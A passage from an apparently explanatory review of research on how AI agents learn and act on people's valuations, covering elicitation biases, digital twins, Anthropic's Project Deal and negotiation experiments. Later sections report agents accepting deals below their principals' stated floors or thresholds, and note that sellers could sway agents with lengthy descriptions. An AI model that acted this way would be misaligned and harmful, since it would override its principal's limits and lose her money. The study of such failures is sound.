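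Another error is to give too little weight to quantity. Morton and Fasolo found that when managers scored investment projects, large projects often got too little credit for their size. Dividing value by cost then ranked small projects too high, and the managers often rejected the ranking for that reason. Feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers, so Ana might be almost as upset at the thought of losing a folder of 400 photographs as one of 4,000. An agent that asked her how bad each loss would be could badly underestimate how much more there is to protect in the larger folder.

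### Order and context

Loss aversion can also tilt a comparison between two options. In an experiment that Morton and Fasolo describe, people chose between a job with little company and a 20-minute commute and a more sociable job with a 60-minute commute. Among those who imagined already having an isolated job ten minutes from home, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute, compared with only 33% of those who imagined leaving a very sociable job with an 80-minute commute.

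This can make the order of an analyst's questions matter. In the even swaps method, a person changes one option in two ways that cancel out, and repeats this until the options differ in only one attribute. No weights are necessary. Suppose Ana is comparing $320,000 in six months with $313,000 in three, and that she would give up $6,000 to complete three months sooner but would want $9,000 to wait three months longer. The agent can proceed in two ways:

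- It can move the slow offer forward to three months. Ana gives up $6,000, so that offer becomes $314,000 and beats $313,000.
- It can move the quick offer back to six months. Ana asks for $9,000 more, so that offer becomes $322,000 and beats $320,000.

The slow offer wins the first time and the quick offer wins the second. Tuomas Lahtinen and Raimo Hämäläinen, who call this problem path dependence, argue that small biases can build up over successive even swaps. An agent can check for it by working in both directions. If the results differ, Ana has no clear preference between the offers, and the agent should tell her so.

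Other influences on people's choices have nothing to do with the options. Carlson and Bond tried to protect people from these influences by having them consider possible features before they saw any options. In one experiment, some students read that backpacks can be made of canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber. The researchers expected the students to form likes and dislikes that later distractions would not change. In a final version, people wrote down the features themselves. Each row below shows how an irrelevant change affected the share of people who chose a particular option.

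| Irrelevant change | Option | Without preparation | With preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of dollar bills instead of clouds | Cheaper backpack | 11% to 47% | 29% to 7% |
| Asking which booking to keep instead of which to cancel | Resort with no extremes | 44% to 64% | 60% to 64% |
| Adding a hotel that is clearly worse than one of the others | The hotel it resembles | 55% to 79% | 82% to 75% |
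| The same, but people list features themselves | The hotel it resembles | 56% to 76% | 58% to 61% |

The groups were small, so no single row is decisive, but the irrelevant change had its expected effect on unprepared people in all four experiments and no significant effect on prepared ones. By the standard of agreement, preparation helped. In the third row, however, the list itself may have swayed people. Even with only two hotels, 82% of prepared people chose the favoured one, compared with 55% of unprepared people. There was no such jump when people wrote their own lists, so an agent would do better to ask Ana which features matter than to supply them.

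### Reconciling the answers

Suppose one method gives $12,000 as the value of five months to Ana and another gives $16,000. The agent could use the average. Vul and Pashler found in 2008 that, for factual estimates, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. But averaging works best on random errors, and if a known bias affects one of Ana's answers, the average keeps half of that bias.

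Letting a person revise her answers, as analysts prefer, works only if she understands the questions. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* proposes training people first on tasks unrelated to their own decision, using values the analyst gives them. Because the values are given, such a task can have a right answer, so the analyst can tell a misunderstanding from a preference, as Cason and Plott could with their $2 card. The approach is promising, but its use by two oyster-habitat managers isn't enough to establish how much it reduces error.

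### What an AI interviewer could apply

Analysts' time is expensive, so most people never get this kind of help. An AI agent could ask the same questions cheaply, but answering them would still take the owner effort. The remedies differ in how well researchers have tested them and in how much work the owner has to do.

| Remedy | Support | Demand on the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer no starting figure | Experiment | None |
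| Start once low and once high | Experiment | A few more questions |
| Say that half the objectives are probably missing, and set a target | Experiments | Several minutes of thought |
| Have the owner list possible features before seeing options | One small experiment | A short writing task |
| Ask about swings instead of importance | Experiments, which show a partial correction | Harder questions |
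| Check weights with a second method | Recommended practice | A second round of questions |
| Train on an unrelated problem | Recommended practice, with a small trial | A separate exercise |

Randomising the starting figure would be easy, but it helps a survey more than it helps an agent with one principal. Across 1,000 respondents, the effects of high and low starting figures roughly cancel out. Ana would get only one starting figure, and a random one could distort her answer as much as one that someone had chosen. If the agent needs a starting figure, it should use both a low and a high one.

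The agent can also check all of Ana's answers for consistency without troubling her, and raise a conflict only when it could change the decision. Resolving the conflict still requires her attention.

AI could help more with listing objectives. Bond and colleagues note that few personal decisions have a ready-made master list of objectives, but a language model can draft one for almost any decision in seconds. The experiment with sample objectives suggests that the agent should show Ana this list only after she has written her own and tried to extend it.

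An AI interviewer could also adapt its questions to the person. Morton and Fasolo report early results suggesting that people good with numbers find numerical scores easier, while people more fluent with words find verbal ratings easier. The interviewer could also notice confusion immediately. Of the 404 people who completed Sun and colleagues' online questionnaire, 84 gave midvalues that were outside the range or all identical, despite seeing a worked example. The form accepted those answers, whereas an agent could have explained the question again.

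Repeated formats and training require the most patience from the owner, so the agent should save them for decisions where an error would be expensive. Half an hour of questions is reasonable when a wrong weight could cost Ana $8,000 on her flat. For a $300 bicycle, she would probably stop answering carefully long before the agent finished.

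## How well AI agents infer preferences from words, choices and data

An agent that sells Ana's bicycle can't interview her at length, but it may have a sentence or two of instructions, a few of her past choices, her records, and data on other people. Researchers have tested how well AI systems infer preferences from each of these, usually by having a system predict what a person will choose and counting how often it is right.

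An agent's accuracy score means little without two comparisons. The first is with a predictor that ignores the person altogether. If 90% of owners would refuse $150 for a bicycle like Ana's, an agent that knows nothing about her can predict a refusal and have a 90% chance of being right. The second is with the person's own consistency, since nobody can predict choices that she makes more or less at random. Many studies lack one of these comparisons.

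### Instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an agent better by describing them or by making choices. The 267 American adults in their analysis each chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices. The table shows how many of these an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted correctly.

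| What the agent had to go on | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| For comparison: a standard economic model of risk, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Choices have a small but statistically significant advantage over written instructions. With the 13 earlier choices, the agent predicted about 9.6 of the 13 new ones correctly, compared with 9.2 with the instructions and 8.5 with neither. Two of the new pairs were so easy that the agent got 99% of them right. On the other 11 it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

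The study can't show how much better an agent could have done. The new lotteries differed in their details from the old ones they resembled, so the experiment didn't measure how often people repeat their own choices. If people are so inconsistent that an agent with perfect knowledge of their tastes would predict only 80% of their choices, the agent in the study achieved 60% of the possible improvement over knowing nothing about their tastes. If an agent with perfect knowledge would predict 95%, the agent in the study achieved only 30%.

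Two past choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the written instructions. Two easy choices raised the agent's score only from 65% to 68%, because most people make the same easy choices. Similarly, an agent learns little from Ana's refusal of $50 for her bicycle, but a refusal of $350 distinguishes her from most owners.

Decisions with more features take more examples to predict. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, to predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. It was right 53% of the time after five examples and 64% after ten. In a separate test with 28 examples, it was right 70.5% of the time. The patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, so real patients might be harder to predict.

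Language models don't always make good use of examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of the person's other decisions, yet a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% right. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a textbook formula did as well as the language model. An agent with a record of Ana's choices should therefore fit a simple model to them, such as the random-utility formula, and use the language model for information that can't be put into a formula directly, such as her messages.

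### Why the instructions fell short

People's instructions did worse mainly because they left things out. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, an agent following them did about as well as one given the choices themselves. Claude's versions were more than six times as long and often mentioned expected value, whereas people tended to write about the highest prize or the best chance.

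Some people's choices are also hard to describe with a rule. Someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. This combination is inconsistent with standard theory, because the second choice is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. The first 13 choices gave each person four opportunities for a reversal of this general kind. Among people with no reversals, instructions worked about as well as choices. For each reversal, the agent that had the instructions did 4.1 percentage points worse, and the agent that had the choices did 2.6 points worse.

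Based on these findings, an agent could draft a description of what Ana seems to want and let her correct it, but she might approve a bad draft. After writing their instructions, the people in the experiment had to pick which of the two agents would decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than half. The quality of the draft also depends on the model. Predictions based on descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were correct 71% of the time, the same as those based on people's own instructions.

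What people say sometimes conflicts with what they have chosen, and models differ in which they follow. When agents had both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If Ana says she wants a quick sale but has always waited for the best price, her agent's choice of buyer for the bicycle may depend on which model it runs on.

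Past choices would probably be less useful for most sales than they were for lotteries. A lottery's prizes and probabilities are all that matter about it, and the new lotteries resembled the old ones. Ana has never sold a bicycle in the week before emigrating, so the agent couldn't learn from her past choices that she would take $150, but she could tell it in one sentence.

### What fills the gaps

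An agent that knows nothing about a person still has to pick something, and its pick reflects tendencies that it acquired in training. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured these tendencies in twelve models. Each model chose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations, and had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then fitted a formula that scores an investment as

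*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return in per cent, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *β* measures how much the model avoids risk. All twelve models avoided risk, but *β* ranged from 0.0031 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.0114 for one of Mistral's.

Suppose an owner's savings could go into a fund that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, or one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 25%. With the Qwen model's *β*, the funds score about 5.6 and 7.8, so Qwen would pick the riskier one. With the Mistral model's *β*, they score about 4.4 and 1.7, so Mistral would pick the safer one. An owner who gave both models the same vague instruction would get different portfolios for reasons unrelated to her.

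The models always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely contradicted themselves across three options. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others often changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two. This shift matters most when two options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model to have a chosen risk attitude, which suggests that developers could give an agent its principal's risk attitude if they knew it.

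Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured the willingness to pay implied by models' choices. They told three models to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs, which varied in price and six other features. They fitted the random-utility formula to the choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars a night, with figures from an earlier study of people's preferences at a Hong Kong hotel.

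| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The figures for people are averages from one hotel, so they are not the right answer for any particular guest. But a guest with those average preferences who let one of these models choose would tend to lose the view and pay for club access and a refundable booking that mattered less to her.

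The high figures for the club came partly from the prompt's lengthy description of the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut that description, Llama's figure fell from 1,874 to 864. A seller could exploit this by writing more about whatever he wants an agent to overvalue.

Information about the user moved the figures in the expected direction, but often much too far. After seeing the user choose the more expensive room three times, the models valued the club at 6 to 10 times their original figures. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club rose to more than HK$92,000 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The formula divides by the weight on price, so a figure that large means only that price had almost no effect on the choice, as might be expected when the company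 is paying. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheapest room every time. But a student might still pay a few dollars more for a booking she could cancel, and an agent that treats "student" as a complete description of her won't learn that.

### Preferences that a question can't reach

An agent can ask a person about whatever it doesn't know, but the person may have no answer. Suppose Ana wants a new bicycle. She can say immediately that she will pay at most $500. She may not know how upright she likes to sit until she has seen a few bicycles, and she can't choose between two kinds of brakes until someone explains the difference. Economists call these search, experience and credence features, respectively.

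*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses this distinction in COPREF, a model of a shopper who begins with preferences about only a few features. The agent can bring out her preference about a search feature by asking a question, but it has to show her an example for an experience feature and give an explanation for a credence feature.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature, and the features they found difficult varied from person to person. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show whether people would have given the same answer a week later.

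They then built a benchmark called COSHOP, in which agents serve simulated shoppers who behave as COPREF describes. Each shopper's target is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly, from a catalogue of at least 26,000 clothes, films or books. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences the conversation has brought out. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

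Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it was given all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed an example or explanation. No model scored above 56% in any of the three catalogues.

| Catalogue | Best model | Target among the five recommendations | Shopper picked the target |
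| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes | GPT-5.2 | 65% | 56% |
| Films | GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 46% |
| Books | GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 20% |

These scores are far above chance, since random picks found the target at most 1% of the time. But the agents were much better at searching than at finding out what to search for. None of the five models regularly explained features that the shopper might not understand. When they showed examples, they often repeated what the shopper had already told them. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm preferences that the shopper had clearly stated.

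GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, did better on average than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used all five turns of conversation, while the larger models tended to stop early and focus on searching. Its average score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of examples with complete ones. Giving it the shopper's past ratings didn't help. Newer models may hold better conversations, but an agent doesn't need a more capable model to describe each bicycle in full.

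The simulated shoppers differ from people in ways that affect how to interpret the scores. Another language model plays each shopper, and only one product, the target, counts as the right answer, whereas Ana might be equally happy with several bicycles. The target also fixes all of the shopper's preferences in advance. The agent determines which of these preferences the shopper forms but can't alter them, and the shopper never changes its mind. Saracay and colleagues call this constructing preferences, but it is closer to Plott's hypothesis that people discover preferences they already have. If Ana's taste in riding positions depended on which bicycle she saw first, COSHOP could not detect it.

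### Bidding on combinations

Valuations are harder to learn when items are worth more together than apart. Ana might pay $120 for a desk and matching chair, but only $50 for the desk alone. Ten items have 1,023 possible combinations, and no one would answer a question about each. This problem arises in combinatorial auctions, which let people bid on combinations of items.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder a proxy, a program that questions her and bids for her. The auction works like this:

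1. Each proxy gives the auctioneer a list of combinations and its estimate of what each is worth to its bidder.
2. The auctioneer finds the division of the items with the highest total value according to the lists, and sets prices.
3. Each proxy determines whether its bidder is satisfied with her share at those prices.
4. If a bidder would rather have something else, her proxy revises its list and the auctioneer tries again. The auction ends when everyone is satisfied.

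An older type of proxy, which uses no language model, asks demand questions and value questions. In a demand question, the proxy gives Ana the prices and asks whether she would prefer a different combination. If she says she would rather have the desk, chair and lamp, it asks value questions, first about what the three are worth to her together and then about what they would be worth without the lamp. If the answer is $120 both times, it drops the lamp and tests the chair and the desk in the same way. The proxy eventually learns her valuation exactly, but it may need one value question per item for every combination that matters to her.

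Huang and colleagues designed several proxies that use a language model to guess some of the answers. One of them begins by asking the bidder an open question about what she wants. If Ana says she is furnishing a study and already has a lamp, the proxy can infer that another lamp adds little value to any combination. It then estimates the value of the combinations it hasn't asked about, and reduces each estimate by a quarter to avoid overpaying. The best of the new proxies came close to the ideal division of the items with as few as a fifth of the questions the older type needed.

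The saving may be smaller with real people. A language model played the bidders from short descriptions, such as one of a shopper named Carlos who likes only red fruit and has $7 to spend. A bidder described in one sentence can tell a proxy everything in one answer. The simulated bidders also answered truthfully and knew what each combination was worth to them. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applied a similar idea to allocating university courses, again with simulated users, and called for careful testing before any university adopts it.

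### Digital twins

Data about a person could replace some of these questions. A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's survey answers or an interview transcript and answers new questions as that person would. Firms are interested in using twins to test products without recruiting anyone. An agent could consult Ana's twin instead of interrupting her.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), an early study, describes AI simulations, or "twins", of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy on average. When the people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy, so the twins were roughly 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

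In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) added a comparison with a predictor that uses no information about the person and answers each question with the other participants' average answer. This predictor beat the language model in all four datasets they examined. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that every prediction was exactly right.

| Dataset | Language model | Average answer |
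| --- | --- | --- |
| Twins' answers in 18 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

To test how well the twins captured differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person's answer to each question was above or below the average. The Twin-2K-500 twins accounted for about 5% of the variation in these differences. Noise doesn't explain the low figure, because 61% of the variation was stable when people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

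Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and like coriander less, and neither fact follows from her age, income or personality. The twins recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. If owners' floor prices behaved like these survey answers, a twin of Ana would reduce the typical error in an estimate of her floor from $80 to about $78, and asking her would reduce it far more.

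More data about a person doesn't necessarily make predictions about them more accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for digital twins with a full set of survey answers and 0.746 for those with only demographic facts such as age and sex. Random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models' predictions of people's personality scores, based on text those people had written, stayed close to the population average.

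Personal data seems to help when it concerns the same subject as the question. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recovered much more about individuals on questions about government policies than on others. An earlier project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews and surveys. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these agents were 86% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers on a general social survey, compared with 74% for agents that had only demographic facts. On games where people made decisions about money, the figure for the interview-based agents was only 66%. Ana's agent would probably learn more about her floor from three messages about the bicycle than from years of unrelated email.

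Twins are more useful for groups. Across the questions in the 18 new studies, the average predicted answer had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answer. However, the predictions for each question varied only about 60% as much as people's answers did. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also reports that twins reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers have tested. A shop might use twins to learn which of two bicycles most people would prefer, as long as it checked the results against some real customers. Twins are less useful to an agent with one principal, because they mostly lack the information about individuals that it needs.

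### How well relatives do

People find it difficult to predict each other's preferences too. The best evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. Researchers ask patients whether they would want a treatment if they had a hypothetical illness, and ask the person who would decide for them, called a surrogate, to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates were right about 68% of the time, across 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin chosen by law.

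Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could test both, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, even though the surrogates had known the patient for years and the rule used no information about the individual patient. The twins similarly did no better than the average answer.

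*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, shows that predictions can be highly accurate overall without reflecting insight into individual preferences. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the 200 patients' answers with 96% accuracy, but always guessing yes would have been 97.5% accurate. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

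It is less clear whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that it didn't. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that reports 71% median agreement between patients and surrogates, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates were substantially more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences. In another study in the review, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. The 1994 result doesn't establish that discussion improved accuracy, because people who discuss their preferences may already know each other better.

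Cheng and colleagues described GPT-4's 70.5% accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but the tasks differed. GPT-4 had 28 examples of how each synthetic patient had answered very similar questions, while surrogates usually had no examples and faced questions to which most patients gave the same answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them about future medical care, and reported 86.7% agreement with it. This is encouraging, but the workshop was too small to show that such agents do better than relatives.

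*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a more general problem with proposals to train a language model on a patient's messages and other records to predict what he would want. If the records contain clear evidence of his wishes, the family can read it without a prediction. If they don't, the model has to rely on something else, and its answer may look more personal than it is. The argument is weaker where the evidence consists of many small clues that no relative would have time to assemble. It applies well to Ana's photographs. If her messages mention that the drive holds the only copies, the agent can quote them. If they don't, there is little evidence to support a confident estimate of what the drive is worth to her.

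### Things people already own

In Project Deal, AI agents traded people's real belongings, but other tests on things people own are hard to find. The rest of the research covers lotteries, hotel rooms, survey questions, medical treatments and simulated shopping. Most of the economic tests concern choosing or buying, and success there may not carry over to selling. In surveys by Chapman and colleagues, people's buying prices for a lottery ticket barely predicted their selling prices for it.

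A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Owners could name the lowest price they would take for each of 20 possessions, using a procedure that rewards honest answers, such as the BDM mechanism. An agent would see some of those prices, read any records the owners agreed to share, ask a few questions and predict the remaining prices. The owners would price everything again a month later to show how consistent their prices are.

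The researchers should score the agent on the difference between each owner's price and the resale price, for the same reason that Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer. Nearly everyone wants more for a car than for a kettle, so an agent that only looked up resale prices would appear to predict owners' prices very well. In Ana's home, it might be within a few dollars on the kettle, but it would be $100 too low on the bicycle and at least $4,940 too low on the drive.

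## What happened when agents acted on the valuations they had

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in the San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then bargained with one another over things like a snowboard, a broken folding bicycle and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone, and the owners met afterwards to hand over the goods.

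### How Project Deal worked

Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Anthropic later paid this out as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes, asking what they would sell, their asking and minimum prices, what they hoped to buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into the agent's standing instructions. The agents then advertised, made offers and closed deals in a channel on the company's Slack.

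Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and the participants didn't find out which until they had completed a survey about all four.

Each person gave one interview, and all four runs used it. Because both models started with the same information about the owner, differences between them reflect how well they bargained and found trading partners.

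| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not significant) |

The median price was $12, so a difference of $2.50 was substantial. In one case, an Opus agent sold the folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The seller received $27 less with the weaker agent, but both prices might have been more than the bicycle was worth to the seller.

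### What the owners noticed

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they got worse prices. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. An average near the middle doesn't establish that most deals were fair, since ratings of deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out.

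The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's results to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey was therefore too small to rule out a moderate preference for the better agent.

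Nearly half the participants (46%) said they would pay for such a service, which suggests they found it useful. But the participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and they were trading things they already wanted to get rid of.

Owners' satisfaction with their deals is a poor test of whether an agent knew what their things were worth to them. Someone who would have sold a lamp for $20 may be pleased to get $30, even if her agent believed she would take no less than $28. If the agent had believed her minimum was $45 and turned down the $30, she would have no deal to rate. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, so most items went unsold. The published results don't show how many of the unsold items had received an offer the owner would have accepted.

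### What a stated minimum can establish

Anthropic used the minimum prices to study whether aggressive instructions worked. Sellers who had asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the two prices each agent had captured:

share captured = (sale price − minimum price) / (asking price − minimum price).

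If Ana asks $480 for her bicycle, gives $400 as her minimum and gets $440, her agent has captured half the gap between her minimum and her asking price. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference to the share of the gap that agents captured.

The calculation assumes that the stated minimum is the lowest price the owner would accept, which the experiment didn't test. If Ana would have refused anything below $430, the sale left her $10 better off instead of $40. If she would have accepted $300, her agent might have turned down a good offer of $350 from someone else.

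Owners had several reasons to give an inaccurate minimum. No mechanism like BDM rewarded them for naming their true one. Owners who expected their agents to give in easily might have named a high minimum as a precaution, while those who wanted colleagues to think them generous might have named a low one. Many had probably never considered what their minimum was. The researchers could have tested the figures by offering owners a small payment to cancel a deal or to accept an offer their agents had refused.

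The owners had also done the most important part of the valuation themselves by choosing what to list, so no agent had to work out that a drive full of family photographs was not for sale. An agent with access to everything in Ana's home, or every file on her computer, would not have that protection.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately from so little information. The agent had identified his taste, but how much he valued another snowboard depended on what he already owned. A list of his belongings, or one more question, would have been more useful than a better understanding of his taste.

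### How a person's instructions carry through

Project Deal suggests that the style of bargaining a person asks for has little effect, but *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found that the full text of a person's instructions can matter a great deal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants earned a bonus based on how much of the $4,000 difference their agents won, and they could test their instructions in simulated negotiations before submitting them.

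Because the experimenters set both valuations, differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained for themselves. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the measured characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as personality and demographics, accounted for about 17%. *Agentic Interactions* also reports that the writers' gender helped predict the outcome, even though the agents had no information about it. This relationship was sometimes the opposite of the one found in negotiations between people.

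Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". Two owners with the same floor price could get quite different amounts because one writes better instructions. According to notes on a talk by Imas, published by Bronevetsky (2026), the experiment's examples of bad instructions included ones that only set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price. An agent can use a floor to reject low offers, but the floor gives it no guidance on how to get more.

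Switching to a better model made little difference in the car negotiations but a clear difference in Project Deal. This may be because the car buyers and sellers wrote and tested detailed strategies, which left less for the model to work out. In Project Deal, agents had to find trading partners among hundreds of listings with only a short interview to guide them. MIT Sloan reports that agents designed to be cold or ruthless tended to do worse than warm ones in a large negotiation competition in 2025, so an owner probably gains little by telling an agent to be tough.

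### Deals worse than no deal

An agent with a correct floor price can still sell below it. Recent experiments tested this by giving agents exact valuations, so any deal worse than no deal was clearly a mistake. How often agents made that mistake depended on how much they had to calculate.

The easiest valuation to act on is a single price. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, told 13 agents the worst price they could accept and had them bargain with a programmed opponent. In 600 of the negotiations, where no price could suit both sides, twelve of the agents never agreed to a deal and the other did so once. The agents differed much more in what they won when a deal was possible. Those that nearly always reached one won between 52% and 69% of the available gain. If Ana's floor is $400 and a buyer will pay up to $500, those shares correspond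 to sale prices of $452 and $469.

Agents have more trouble when they must work out what a deal is worth. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment. The agents had the profit formulas and instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The least capable group of models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable.

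Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers. A seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, agreed to a loss-making contract in 36.2% of its negotiations here, although it never went past its limit in Zhang and colleagues' no-deal cases. A model that reliably stays within a floor of $400 when given one may therefore fail when it has to calculate the floor itself.

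Deals with several parts can cause similar errors. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over five issues, such as a project's budget and location. Each agent had a private score for every option and was supposed to reject any deal whose scores added up to less than its threshold. A decision analyst would help Ana build this kind of value function for her flat. The rate of agreements in which an agent accepted less than its threshold ranged from 0% to 67.8%. The highest rate was for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, and it fell to 14.7% when the model could reason before answering.

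Even when agents stay above the floor, they may not make good use of a detailed valuation. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that when agents negotiated over several attributes, their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each attribute. If Ana spends half an hour explaining how she would trade price against completion date, her agent could still settle near the first buyer's opening offer.

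A simple program can prevent much of this by calculating what a deal is worth from the owner's figures and blocking any deal below her floor, even if the language model has agreed to it. The check is only as accurate as those figures, and it doesn't help when the agent accepts a deal above the floor but could have got more.

### Keeping a floor price secret

An agent that knows its principal's floor can also reveal it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks such as disputing a bill or selling a used item. Each agent had a floor it must never go below and a higher threshold for accepting an offer without asking. It needed the principal's approval for offers between the two.

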